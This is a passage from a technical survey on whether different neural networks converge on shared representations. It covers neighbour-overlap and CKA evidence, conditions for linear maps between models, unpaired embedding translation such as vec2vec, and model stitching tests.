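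Koepke and colleagues tested the effect of collection size by keeping 1,024 items as queries and enlarging the collection searched for their nearest neighbours. With ten neighbours per query, the overlap between DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 in the original collection to 0.008 among 15 million items. With one neighbour, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. But when they used the nearest 1% of the collection instead of a fixed number of neighbours, the overlap stayed about the same as the collection grew. Among a million items, better language models no longer had higher overlap on the ten nearest neighbours, though they did on the nearest 1%.

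An overlap of 0.008 among 15 million items is still far above chance. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would share the same neighbours at every scale, so an above-chance overlap shows some shared structure but not convergence. They also found that pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept an overlap between 0.35 and 0.62 under the same enlargement, which makes it hard to dismiss their result as an artefact of the larger collection. Ten neighbours among 1,024 items are about the nearest 1%, so the "local" agreement Gröger and colleagues found may be agreement about broad categories.

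Koepke and colleagues also found that the trend with capability was less regular than it had looked. They compared 55 language models with the vision model DINOv2. On benchmarks of science, general knowledge, mathematics and logic, recent language models did not follow the trend set by older ones, and their overlap with DINOv2 levelled off. The old trend partly continued on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and on a measure of text prediction. The comparison used only versions of DINOv2 for vision, so the plateau might reflect a limit of that model. The test can't rule out further gains in overlap if both the language and vision models improve.

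They also tested whether poor captions explain the gap by giving language models captions of up to 500 words for a standard set of ImageNet photographs. Agreement between vision and language models rose with caption length but stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. Measured by RSA, it reached only 51–58% of the agreement between two good vision models. So the cap that Huh and colleagues left as an open question does seem to matter, and longer captions don't remove it.

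### Relations without distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* raises a different objection to the Aristotelian hypothesis. Unlike neighbour overlap, CKA is global and depends on distances, and either difference could explain why only neighbour overlap still shows a trend.

The paper separates them with a global measure that ignores distances. For each network, it builds a minimum spanning tree, which connects all the inputs with the smallest possible total length. It then counts the links that two networks' trees share. Across the same 204 pairs, this overlap rose with capability much as neighbour overlap did, even after calibration.

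The paper then adds distances. After rescaling each network's distances, it gives every shared neighbour or link a weight

w = exp( −|log(d_X / d_Y)| / τ )

where d_X and d_Y are its lengths in the two networks, and a smaller τ makes the test stricter. If two distances differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 at τ = 1, 0.39 at τ = 0.1 and almost zero at τ = 0.01. Shared neighbours kept 86%, 39% and 6% of their original alignment score at these three settings, and shared links did about the same.

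Some decline is inevitable, because the weights can only lower the score. But the trend with capability also flattened as the test became stricter, which matters more. The paper concludes that networks converge in relational structure, both locally and globally, but much less in their distances. A rough calculation from its figures suggests that the distances between shared neighbours typically differ by about 10–20%. Distances in spaces with many dimensions tend to be similar, so errors of that size could easily change which of two inputs is closer.

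### Four studies and one lattice

Shi and colleagues argue that these studies can disagree because their tests differ in strength. They call one test stronger than another if every pair of networks that passes the first also passes the second. Equal distances guarantee the same order of all distances, which guarantees the same neighbours and the same spanning tree. Neighbours and spanning trees don't determine each other, so they are on separate branches of the resulting lattice. Under the Lattice Representation Hypothesis, the set of tests two networks pass describes what they share, and the way networks are trained determines which tests separate training runs will reliably pass.

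On this view, the Platonic hypothesis is a claim at the top of the lattice, supported by evidence from near the bottom. Koepke and colleagues' larger collections move the neighbour test to shorter distances, which at least partly explains the fall in overlap. Koepke and colleagues say much the same, so this view places their result in a wider scheme more than it refutes it.

Shi and colleagues' reply to the spanning-tree result is more damaging. Every minimum spanning tree links each input to its nearest neighbour. In the pairs they examined, these links made up about 88% of those shared by two trees, so the tree measure mostly repeats neighbour overlap with k = 1. The remaining links matched more often than chance in nearly all pairs, but it was unclear whether this agreement rose with model size. The spanning trees are therefore weak evidence for global relational convergence, though it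 may exist.

Shi and colleagues also dispute the finding that CKA no longer rises with model size after calibration. Gröger and colleagues report the highest score over all pairs of layers and calibrate that maximum. The chance level of CKA varies between layers, and Shi and colleagues found that the layers with the highest chance level determine the threshold, even if the best observed score comes from other layers. If that chance level grows faster with model size than the score does, calibration can turn a rise in the score into a fall without any change in the representations.

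They tested this on four families of language models, comparing each with 17 vision models. The figures below are rank correlations between model size and the highest CKA score. A value of 1 means the score always rose with size, and −1 means it always fell.

| Language models | Parameters | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
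| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| Pythia | 0.07 to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In Pythia, the raw score grew faster than the chance level, so the trend remained after calibration. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the direction of the calibrated CKA trend did not change in any of the four families. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question, which seems right. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA results each cover three model sizes, too few for a trend to be statistically significant.

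Shi and colleagues' own checks also give reason to doubt any of these trends. Huh and colleagues limited extreme values in the vectors before comparing them. When Shi and colleagues left out this step for BLOOMZ at middle depth, the trend in CKA changed from 0.70 to −1.00 and the trend in neighbour overlap from 0.84 to −0.92. Omitting a routine data-preparation step therefore reversed the neighbour-overlap trend, which had persisted under every form of calibration.

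The remaining differences don't look like a mere stretching of distances either. Shi and colleagues fitted increasingly flexible curves to map one network's distances onto the other's. Curves that preserve the order of distances explained almost nothing beyond what a straight line explained, so vision and language models differ in which inputs they place closer together.

### Language models compared with one another

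Most of this dispute is about images and text. Exchange between AI systems is usually between two language models, for which the evidence of similarity is much stronger. Both models can read the same sentences, so the one-to-one assumption, which fails for photographs and captions, holds for them.

Koepke and colleagues' controls included OpenLLaMA models with 3 and 13 billion parameters, which stayed similar even when the collection grew to 15 million items. Those models are closely related, but six language models from different families also agreed on the finer order of captions within a single ImageNet category, with RSA scores of 0.94–0.98. Shi and colleagues made a similar comparison using existing pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their random seeds. As the number of inputs rose from 256 to 16,384, the pairs' overlap in ten nearest neighbours hardly changed, while the overlap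 between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085.

*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared a varied set of open-weight models on sentences. It reports strong alignment in the full pattern of distances and weaker alignment in the neighbourhoods around each sentence. This result is compatible with the Aristotelian hypothesis, although it looks like the reverse, because Gröger and colleagues asked whether agreement between vision and language models rises with capability, not how much two language models agree.

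Models can have highly similar representations before any training. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 16 language models from eight families on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. Versions of the models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864 with each other, while the trained models averaged 0.612. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity comes from the shared transformer architecture and that training makes the models less alike.

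With only 800 inputs, even two sets of pure noise with 4,096 units would have a CKA of about 0.84. But neighbour overlap, which has a chance level below 0.01 in this experiment, was also higher for untrained models than for trained ones (0.592 against 0.435), so the untrained models evidently did agree. This may be because random layers roughly preserve the similarities in their input, so both models still reflect which words the problems have in common. If so, training replaces a trivial kind of agreement with a more useful kind that scores lower. Studies claiming that two models learned the same representation should therefore include untrained models as a baseline, which calibration by shuffling doesn't provide.

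Usama and Chang also divided each model at the layer where a simple classifier could first predict whether its answer would be correct. Average CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They infer that models encode a problem in similar ways but produce their answers differently. They also report a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274, so the size of the gap may depend a lot on how one divides the layers.

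Usama and Chang found that models agreed more on problems that at most four of the 14 models solved (CKA 0.897) than on problems that at least ten solved (0.830). One might expect the reverse if models were converging on an accurate picture of the world. In mathematics, however, agreement was higher on easy problems (0.89) than on hard ones (0.76). Usama and Chang suggest that models that succeed at arithmetic must work alike because there are few correct ways to do it, but they say that this explanation came after the result and needs its own test.

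Two models can also hold the same information without using it. Usama and Chang trained a classifier to predict from one model's hidden states whether that model would answer correctly, then applied it to another model. It was right 66% of the time, while always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time. When they removed this information from a model's hidden states, only 1.5% of its answers changed, or 5.5% in a larger test. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the margin was small and few problems were usable. Still, a sender might transmit information that the receiver also represents but does not use.

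### Shared geometry and shared content

Fodor and Lepore's objection that similar states need not have similar content also applies to the Platonic hypothesis. Landau and Keren (2026) make a related objection in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, using Fodor's disjunction problem. Suppose a network has an internal state that usually occurs when it sees a dog, but also when it sees a horse in poor light. The state could mean "dog" and be mistaken about the horse, or it could mean "dog, or horse in poor light" and be correct in both cases. Comparing the network with another one doesn't settle which meaning is right, because the other network may respond to horses in the same way.

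Landau and Keren interpret a state by looking at what the rest of the system does with it. If the state leads the system to throw a stick, and success depends on a dog being there, then "dog" is the better interpretation. This is another reason for work on latent communication to test what the receiver does with a hidden state, in addition to measuring similarity.

Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, accept that different networks share a structure but reject the Platonic interpretation. They point out that one can believe in this structure without believing that it is growing, is accurate, is becoming more accurate or captures the fundamental nature of reality. The word for "dragon", for example, is close to the words for serpents and monsters in both English and Portuguese, though dragons don't exist. People who talk about the world in similar ways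 can produce a shared geometry even where it matches nothing in the world.

*Reality and Practice* develops a similar view from Wittgenstein's later work. It accepts the measurements but interprets the shared geometry as reflecting how people use words and images at a particular time, and that use changes. If this is right, models trained on text from different periods or communities might become less alike, and a translator that works for today's models could need refitting later.

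### What would follow for exchanging states

If the full Platonic hypothesis were true, exchanging hidden states between models would be fairly simple. The distances between representations of different inputs would be nearly the same in any two capable models, so a rotation and perhaps a change of scale would convert one model's hidden states into the other's. Developers could fit one map from each model to a common space instead of a separate map for every pair.

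The Aristotelian hypothesis would allow a more limited exchange, sufficient for retrieval but not for translating every hidden state with a single rotation. If Koepke and colleagues are right about images and text, a vision model could convey the presence of a car to a language model more reliably than the car's exact pose. Two language models could probably exchange more. Usama and Chang's results suggest taking the message from the layers before the models' answers become fixed.

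The lattice view narrows the question of convergence to whether two models agree in the respect that a given translator needs. A linear translator doesn't need equal distances, or even the same neighbours. Shi and colleagues showed this with linear autoencoders, simple networks that compress their input and reconstruct it. Without a penalty on large weights, none of 48 pairs of runs matched on neighbours, distances or CKA within the chosen tolerance, however much data they had. In theory, though, runs that reach the best solution on the same data differ only by an invertible linear map. A linear translator could therefore convert one network's hidden states exactly into the other's, even though the two have failed to converge by most of the measures in this dispute.

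## Fitting a map from one network's space to another's

Theory predicts an exact linear map between two linear autoencoders and, under certain conditions, between the last layers of two language models. This is a useful starting point for choosing what kind of map to fit.

### When a linear map must exist

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that if two models give every output the same probability for every input, their last hidden states differ only by an invertible linear map. The theorem covers models that score each output y by the dot product of the last hidden state f(x) and a vector g(y), then apply softmax, as language models do for each token.

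The proof is short. Softmax divides every token's score by the same total, which cancels in the ratio of two probabilities:

log [ p(nine) / p(ten) ] = (g(nine) − g(ten))·f(x)

For "The last ferry leaves at", with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, the left side is 0.51. A second model with the same probabilities satisfies the same equation with its own vectors, so every pair of tokens gives a linear equation that connects the two hidden states. If the hidden states contain M numbers, M independent equations are enough:

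L′ᵀf′(x) = Lᵀf(x), and therefore f′(x) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀf(x)

The columns of L and L′ are differences between output vectors, such as g(nine) − g(ten). The resulting map is the same for every input. If the condition held exactly, one could calculate the map from the two output matrices without running either model.

The M differences must be linearly independent, which Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition. This requires at least M + 1 possible outputs. A language model with 50,000 tokens and a few thousand hidden dimensions has enough outputs, but a classifier with ten classes and 512 hidden units does not. Both models also need the same list of outputs, which rules out most pairs with different tokenizers. The theorem assumes hidden states of equal width, though *All or None* (2024) extends it to unequal widths by relating the two models on a smaller subspace.

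Separately trained models never give exactly the same probabilities, so Roeder and colleagues also measured how close their representations come to being linearly related. They ran about 2,000 sentences through the four sizes of GPT-2 and compared the models' representations using SVCCA. The last layers were much more linearly related than the three earlier layers they tested. In small image models, the relationship became closer to linear with more training data and more hidden units.

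### Similar outputs are not enough

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that a small KL divergence between two models' outputs doesn't guarantee that a linear map approximately relates their representations. KL divergence is the usual measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

KL divergence weights each output by its probability, so unlikely ones barely affect it. Suppose one model gives "zebra" a one-in-a-million chance of being the next word and another gives it one in a billion. This difference adds less than 0.00001 to the KL divergence, but it changes the log ratios in Roeder and colleagues' proof by 6.9.

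Nielsen and colleagues' counterexample uses this gap. In one model, the output vectors for the labels point in different directions around a circle, and each input's hidden state points closest to the vector for the correct label. A second model has the labels in a different order around the circle, and its hidden states are rearranged to match. Lengthening the output vectors in both models makes both almost certain of the same answers. In the paper's simulation, the KL divergence between the models' outputs fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 as the vectors grew from length 3 to 18. The mean CCA between the hidden states never rose above 0.001, because no linear map can undo the reordering.

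Something similar happened in real training. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of object, with only two dimensions in the last hidden state. In one run the trucks lay between cars and ships, and in another they lay between cars and horses. The two runs had nearly the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but the mean CCA between them was 0.55. This is weaker evidence than the proof because the KL divergence between the runs was about 1.1, which isn't small. In two dimensions, each class also has only two neighbours, so the order probably matters less in wider networks.

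A follow-up paper, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), proved that closeness does guarantee a nearly linear relationship if it is measured between the models' logits, their scores before softmax. KL divergence gives a guarantee only if no output's probability falls below a minimum τ. Even then, the squared distance between logits can be up to 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With 50,000 tokens, τ is at most 1/50,000, so this factor is at least 23 million and the guarantee is useless in practice. The logit result does help a developer who trains the receiver to imitate the sender. In experiments on synthetic data and images, students that matched their teacher's logits kept more of its linear structure than students that minimised KL divergence.

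Theory therefore gives a reason to try a linear map first between two models from different companies, but it doesn't guarantee that the map will work. The theoretical support is even weaker for earlier layers, where Nielsen and colleagues describe the corresponding result as an open problem.

### From renumbering to a neural network

Researchers run the same inputs through both models and fit a map to the paired vectors. A more flexible map can correct for more kinds of difference between the two spaces, but it usually needs more pairs. Below, X is the sender's table of vectors and Y is the receiver's, both centred.

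The most constrained map is a permutation, which only renumbers the units. To find it, one correlates every unit in the first network with every unit in the second and picks the one-to-one matching with the highest total correlation. A few hundred to a thousand inputs may be enough. If the units' activity were random noise, the best of 4,096 unrelated candidates would correlate with a given unit at about 0.35 over 100 inputs and 0.11 over 1,000, so a true partner with a correlation of 0.5 would stand out.

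Neuron matching fails when the two networks spread the same information over different combinations of units. Since one can rotate all of a transformer's hidden states without changing its output, there is little reason to expect a unit in one model to have a single partner in another. Matching is more promising inside the feed-forward part, where the nonlinear step acts on each unit separately. *Shared Geometry as a Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, 2026) mentions earlier work that found such partners, named Rosetta Neurons, in separately trained vision models.

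Matching directions instead of units may also work. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions along which the activity is as statistically independent as possible. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, ICA can reduce an unknown rotation between two networks to a reordering with some signs flipped, and reports that this works on existing pretrained models.

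A rotation, which here includes reflections, is the next step up. The rotation used in the Procrustes distance can also translate from X to Y. It is Q = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of XᵀY. Dropping Σ removes all stretching and keeps only the change of direction. For example, suppose the sender has "ferry" at (2, 0) and "apple" at (0, 1), while the receiver has them at (0, 2) and (−1, 0). XᵀY then has the rows (0, 4) and (−1, 0), with singular values 4 and 1. Replacing both singular values with 1 gives a Q with the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), which is a quarter turn. It maps both words exactly and would send a third word at (1, 3) to (−3, 1).

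Now suppose the receiver had "apple" at (−3, 0). Procrustes would return the same Q and still put "apple" at (−1, 0), in the right direction but at a third of the right distance, because a rotation can't correct uneven stretching. Procrustes also needs about as many independent pairs as there are dimensions, because the pairs don't determine the map in directions they don't cover. If the two models have different widths, one can pad the shorter vectors with zeros, as *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment* (Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues, 2023) does.

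An affine map, y = xW + b, allows any matrix W and adds a constant shift. It would put the stretched "apple" in the right place. For 4,096 dimensions it has 16.8 million free numbers, about twice as many as a rotation, and needs at least 4,097 pairs. With only slightly more pairs than that, ordinary least squares also fits the noise in them, so it helps to have several times as many pairs or to penalise large weights.

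Maiorca and colleagues compared these maps using about as many pairs as dimensions. They trained a classifier on one encoder's vectors, then gave it mapped vectors from another encoder. The scores are averages over many pairs of encoders, and a perfect score is 1. "Linear" means an affine map without the shift.

| Task | Original encoder | No map | Rotation | Linear | Affine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
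| CIFAR-10 (images, 10 classes) | 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-100 (images, 100 classes) | 0.76 | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| TREC (types of question) | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| DBpedia (topics of articles) | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The linear map can represent any rotation, yet it did worse than the rotation on all four tasks, which suggests that it had too many free parameters for so few training pairs. The affine map probably beat the linear one because Maiorca and colleagues fitted it by gradient descent instead of least squares. Its constant shift adds little when the vectors are already centred. Results varied a lot between pairs of encoders, especially on text, so the small differences between the rotation and the affine map are weak evidence that either is better.

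A map can work on texts unlike the paired texts used to fit it. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) fitted affine maps between five embedding models, including ones from Google, OpenAI and Cohere, using only Wikipedia or film reviews. The maps kept most of the accuracy on unrelated classification tasks, and adding 64 or 128 examples from the task closed most of the remaining gap.

A nonlinear network is the least constrained map. It could move the trucks in Nielsen and colleagues' classifiers to their new place on the circle, which no affine map can do. But fitting it has no closed-form solution, no fixed number of pairs is enough, and the fit may be poor on inputs unlike those used in training. A flexible map can also make up for differences between two models, so a large network translating well between them is weaker evidence that they were alike than a rotation doing so.

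### Describing an input by its landmarks

Instead of fitting a map, one can describe every input in terms that both networks share. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, choose a set of anchor inputs a₁, …, a_k and replace each vector with its cosine similarities to the anchors:

r(x) = ( cos(f(x), f(a₁)), …, cos(f(x), f(a_k)) )

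In the example below, the anchors are "train", "apple" and "harbour". The second network's space is a copy of the first's, rotated by 90 degrees and doubled in size.

| Word | First network | Second network | Cosine with "ferry" in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ferry | (4, −3) | (6, 8) | |
| train | (5, 0) | (0, 10) | 0.80 |
| apple | (0, 5) | (−10, 0) | −0.60 |
| harbour | (3, −4) | (8, 6) | 0.96 |

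The description of "ferry" is (0.80, −0.60, 0.96) in both networks, although the word's original coordinates in the two networks are quite different. The description has one number per anchor, so the networks can have different widths. However, it changes if one network's vectors are shifted or unevenly stretched. Centring the vectors corrects for the shift but not for the uneven stretching.

Moschella and colleagues tested this on about 20,000 English words in Word2Vec and FastText, two older sets of word embeddings trained on different data. When they described each word using 300 random anchors, its closest match in the other space was usually the same word. With the original coordinates, this almost never happened.

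Anchors are still paired data, since both networks have to process them or close equivalents. Moschella and colleagues used reviews and their machine translations as anchors to connect a Spanish encoder to a classifier trained on English reviews. The classifier's score rose from 44 to 83 out of 100, and it reached 79 when the anchors were parallel sentences from Wikipedia. Using too few anchors loses information, because the description leaves out anything that doesn't affect similarity to an anchor. The one image encoder with more dimensions than anchors had the largest losses.

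Relative representations also require retraining the later part of the receiving network to use them as input. A directly fitted map avoids this, and Maiorca and colleagues found that it worked better with the same anchors. On CIFAR-100, a fitted rotation scored 0.71, compared with 0.30 for relative representations.

### Translating without pairs

Anyone who can run both models can easily produce pairs by giving each the same text, but someone who has only a database of embeddings from an unknown model cannot. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) addressed this case in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* with vec2vec, which learns from two collections of embeddings of different texts. They present it as evidence for a stronger form of the convergence hypothesis, which holds that the shared structure is enough to learn a translation.

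The system has an input adapter A and an output adapter B for each model, and a network T that both directions share. To translate from model 1 to model 2, it computes

F₁(x) = B₂(T(A₁(x)))

The input adapter maps an embedding into a common space, T processes it there, and the output adapter maps the result into the other model's embedding space. All the parts are small nonlinear networks.

Training combines four losses. For the adversarial loss, networks called discriminators learn to distinguish translated embeddings from genuine ones, while the translator learns to produce embeddings that they classify as genuine. This makes translations plausible but not necessarily correct, since the discriminators could still accept the output of a translator that turned every text about ferries into one about apples. The cycle-consistency loss, ‖F₂(F₁(x)) − x‖², therefore penalises the difference between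 an embedding and the result of translating it to the other space and back. A translator that swapped ferries and apples in both directions would also keep this loss low, so another loss penalises changes in the dot products between pairs of embeddings. The final loss penalises changes to an embedding when it is mapped into the common space and back to its own model's space.

Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec on embeddings of a million passages from each of two encoders, then used it to find the matching embedding among 8,192 candidates. Across 20 directions between five text encoders, the closest candidate was correct in 82% to 100% of cases. The weakest pair was E5 and GTR. Some of the perfect scores mean little, because GTE, E5 and Stella all build on an earlier model, BERT, and their embeddings matched almost perfectly without translation.

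Other limits were more serious. CLIP was trained on captions and images together, and translation from GTE to CLIP found the right match in less than 1% of cases, ranking it 3,233rd on average. The best result with CLIP was 72%, from CLIP to Granite. On medical records, which differ greatly from the training text, accuracy between E5 and GTR fell to 1% in both directions. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs. For GTE to GTR, removing any one of three loss terms reduced accuracy from 91% to zero, but so did leaving the training settings untuned. Each loss term may therefore matter less than the drop from removing it suggests.

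The translations still preserved a good deal of content. Jha and colleagues reconstructed text from translated embeddings of 50 company emails. A language model judged that up to 80% of the reconstructions revealed something about the original email for the best pairs of encoders.

### A linear version and its limits

*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) replaced this training with a procedure that produces one linear map. It first sorts each model's embeddings into 20 clusters and matches the two sets of clusters so that similarities between clusters agree as closely as possible. The cluster centres then serve as anchors for relative representations. After 30 such rounds, the method pairs each embedding with the average of its 50 nearest neighbours in the other space and fits a rotation to these pairs. It repeats the pairing and fitting, averaging successive rotations.

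The table gives the share of correct first matches for some of the directions that both papers tested.

| Direction | No translation | vec2vec | mini-vec2vec |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTE to Stella | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Granite to GTR | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Stella to GTR | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| GTR to E5 | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| E5 to GTR | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.96 |

Dar's method used about 26,000 embeddings per model and took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while vec2vec took one to seven days on a graphics card. Dar's method sometimes converged on a worse map for GTR and GTE, but its accuracy was still about 90% in those cases. Since a nearly rigid map does as well as a nonlinear one, the nonlinear parts of vec2vec were probably unnecessary for these encoders.

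Tests in 2026 moved on to images and text, where the two spaces have less in common. Schnaus and colleagues fitted rotations between seven vision models and three language models without any paired examples. They measured the share of candidates that lie closer to the translated vector than the true match does, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 0 for a perfect map. The average was 0.154 for their method, GeoWarP, and 0.223 for mini-vec2vec, while vec2vec was generally close to random. CLIP, which learned from 400 million image–caption pairs, scored 0.0006. With 1,000 candidates, GeoWarP would rank about 150 wrong captions ahead of the right one, so it finds the general subject of an image but rarely the exact caption. It worked better for pairs of models with higher CKA.

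Adding more models can improve the map considerably. *From Pairwise to Collective* (Yin, Mao and colleagues, 2026) first fitted a separate map for each of 21 pairs of vision and text encoders, and 68 of the 105 runs failed, meaning their error was above 0.05 on the same measure. The improved method first combined all the vision encoders into one space and all the text encoders into another. This required no captions, because every vision encoder can process the same images and every text encoder the same texts. A single map between the two combined spaces then aligned every pair, and the average error fell from 0.146 to 0.010.

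Unpaired data can also supplement a small paired set. *SOTAlign* (2026) combined 10,000 image–caption pairs with a million unpaired images and texts. The unpaired data helped more when it resembled the paired data. When random vectors replaced it, performance was close to that of using the pairs alone.

### Why a working state is harder

All the unpaired methods above translate one embedding per text or image. A language model's working state is much larger. For a 1,000-token text, a model with 36 layers produces 36,000 hidden states, and another model's tokenizer may divide the text at different points.

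Embeddings are also easier to map because developers train embedding models to place texts with similar meanings close together, which pushes different models toward similar arrangements. Next-token training doesn't directly require this of a middle layer, whose output only has to suit the layers after it. The identifiability theorem likewise covers only the last hidden state, and *Ventriloquist LLMs* describes the affine relationship it found as a property of late stages.

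The tests are also less demanding, since picking the right text out of 8,192 requires only 13 bits. In Dar's experiments, after subtracting the mean, the translated vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.49 to 0.71 with the true ones, yet the first match was almost always correct. At a cosine of 0.5, only a quarter of a vector's squared length lies along the right direction. Search still works if every other text is further away, but a receiver's next layer would process the other three quarters as well and pass the errors on to later layers and tokens. A rotation or affine map fitted to real pairs should come closer, but a high retrieval score alone doesn't show that the receiver could compute with the result.

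## Testing the map by joining two networks

Stitching joins one network's early layers to another's late layers through a small map, to test whether the second network can compute with a translated state from the first. If the joined network still classifies photographs or predicts text well, the translation was good enough for those late layers.

### The procedure

1. Freeze both trained networks, so that neither can adjust to the other. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, found that if the receiver keeps training, the test can fail to distinguish a trained sender from a random one.
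2. Choose a layer in each network. If the architectures are the same, researchers usually take the same layer in both.
3. Insert a map between the two layers, usually an affine one. Convolutional networks, which keep a grid of vectors for different parts of an image, get the same affine map at every position.
4. Train only the map.
5. Measure the joined network's error on new inputs and subtract the receiver's original error. Bansal and colleagues call the difference the stitching penalty. The sender's own error is worth comparing too, because a join that does worse than the sender alone has gained nothing.
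6. Repeat the test with a sender whose weights are random. Such a sender has learned nothing, so whatever the joined network achieves comes from the map and the receiver. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) uses this to measure "unwanted learning" by the map.

A penalty of three percentage points is easy to interpret, whereas the difference between a CKA of 0.8 and 0.9 is not. The penalty also depends on direction, since network A may work as a sender to B even if B doesn't work as a sender to A.

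Choosing which layers to join is difficult when the architectures differ. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* proves that kernel alignment, a close relative of CKA, bounds the error after stitching, but a bound can be too loose to guide the choice in practice. Sanyal, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *KLAS*, took a set of joins that worked well between a small and a large image transformer and checked how many of them each selection method would have picked. CKA recovered 5.5% of the set, a simple rule based on layer position 61%, and their own method 89%. Their method attaches a linear classifier to each layer and compares the classifiers' predictions, so it measures whether two layers support the same answers.

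### Joins across seeds, data and objectives

Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced stitching in 2015. According to *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021), Lenc and Vedaldi's joined image networks often came close to the accuracy of the originals, and the early layers could even come from a network trained for another task. In one case, early layers trained on photographs of places worked in AlexNet, an object classifier.

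Csiszárik and colleagues joined networks that had the same architecture but different random seeds. Joined ResNet-20s, convolutional networks trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, kept nearly all of the receiver's accuracy at most layers. The worst join, just after the first layer, kept 80%. Wider networks joined better. Accuracy could also fall surprisingly little when one network was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the other on celebrities' faces.

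Bansal and colleagues independently found that joining networks trained from different seeds added at most about 3 points of error on CIFAR-10, and networks trained on entirely separate images gave similar results. They also joined networks with different objectives. On ImageNet, connecting senders trained without labels to a receiver trained with labels raised the error by at most about 5 points. In a smaller version of this experiment, the increase never exceeded 3 points, although the CKA between the same networks ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer.

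Even poor training could produce useful early layers. Early layers from a network that had only learned to tell animals from objects, or from one trained with half its labels randomised, could replace the first half of a ten-class classifier without reducing its accuracy. Better senders sometimes improved the receiver, as when a receiver trained on 10,000 images became more accurate with early layers from a network trained on 25,000.

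Joining networks this way may help hospitals, which often can't share patient data but can share trained networks. In *Sharing Knowledge without Sharing Data*, Guijt, Thierens and colleagues (2025) combined networks trained on different institutions' scans to outline anatomical structures. Averaging the two networks' final predictions improved generalisation but lowered accuracy on each institution's own data. Translating their internal states and averaging them at one well-placed join recovered much of that accuracy and kept the better generalisation.

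### How a map can exploit the receiver

Bansal and colleagues took their results as evidence that good networks learn similar representations. Later work has weakened this inference, because of how they trained the map. If f is the sender and g the receiver, there are two main ways to train a map T:

- Task-loss matching minimises the average of loss( g_late(T(f_early(x))), y ), where y is the correct answer.
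- Direct matching minimises the average of ‖T(f_early(x)) − g_early(x)‖², the distance from the state that the receiver itself would have produced.

Task-loss matching rewards any state that leads to the right answer. Suppose the receiver's late layers output "cat" whenever the first of two numbers is larger than the second, and the receiver's own states for cats lie near (3, 1). A map that sends cats to (300, −200) would lead to the right output for every cat. Direct matching would penalise that map heavily because the receiver never produces such a state.

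Trained maps behave this way. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, trained ten convolutional networks and ten vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and tried joins between all their layers. They reasoned that a layer should best match itself within its own network, and the layer in the same position in another network. The table shows how often each method picked the expected layer.

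| Method | Same network, convolutional | Same network, transformer | Other network, convolutional | Other network, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss matching | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Direct matching | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |

Task-loss matching often rated a layer as more similar to some other layer than to itself. Balogh and Jelasity also trained detectors to recognise states unlike the receiver's own. In most cases these could separate the translated states from the receiver's almost perfectly, even though the joined networks were usually accurate. Direct matching doesn't always work either. Its 12% in the last column is barely better than guessing among the transformers' 12 layers.

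Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, went further by choosing senders that had almost nothing in common with the receiver. One receiver recognised handwritten digits with 99% accuracy, while its sender had been trained only on patches of plain colour, one colour per class. After training on colour patches, the map let the digit network classify the patches with 100% accuracy, wherever the two networks were joined. In another test, a birdsong recogniser classified photographs from ten ImageNet classes with 88% accuracy when joined just before its final classifier, but with only 15% accuracy when joined at the first block of layers.

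They then replaced the sender with random vectors, one for each ImageNet class. They added noise to each vector to make many examples, and trained a map from these clusters into an ImageNet classifier. From the third block onward, accuracy was between 97% and 100%, compared with the classifier's 76% on real photographs.

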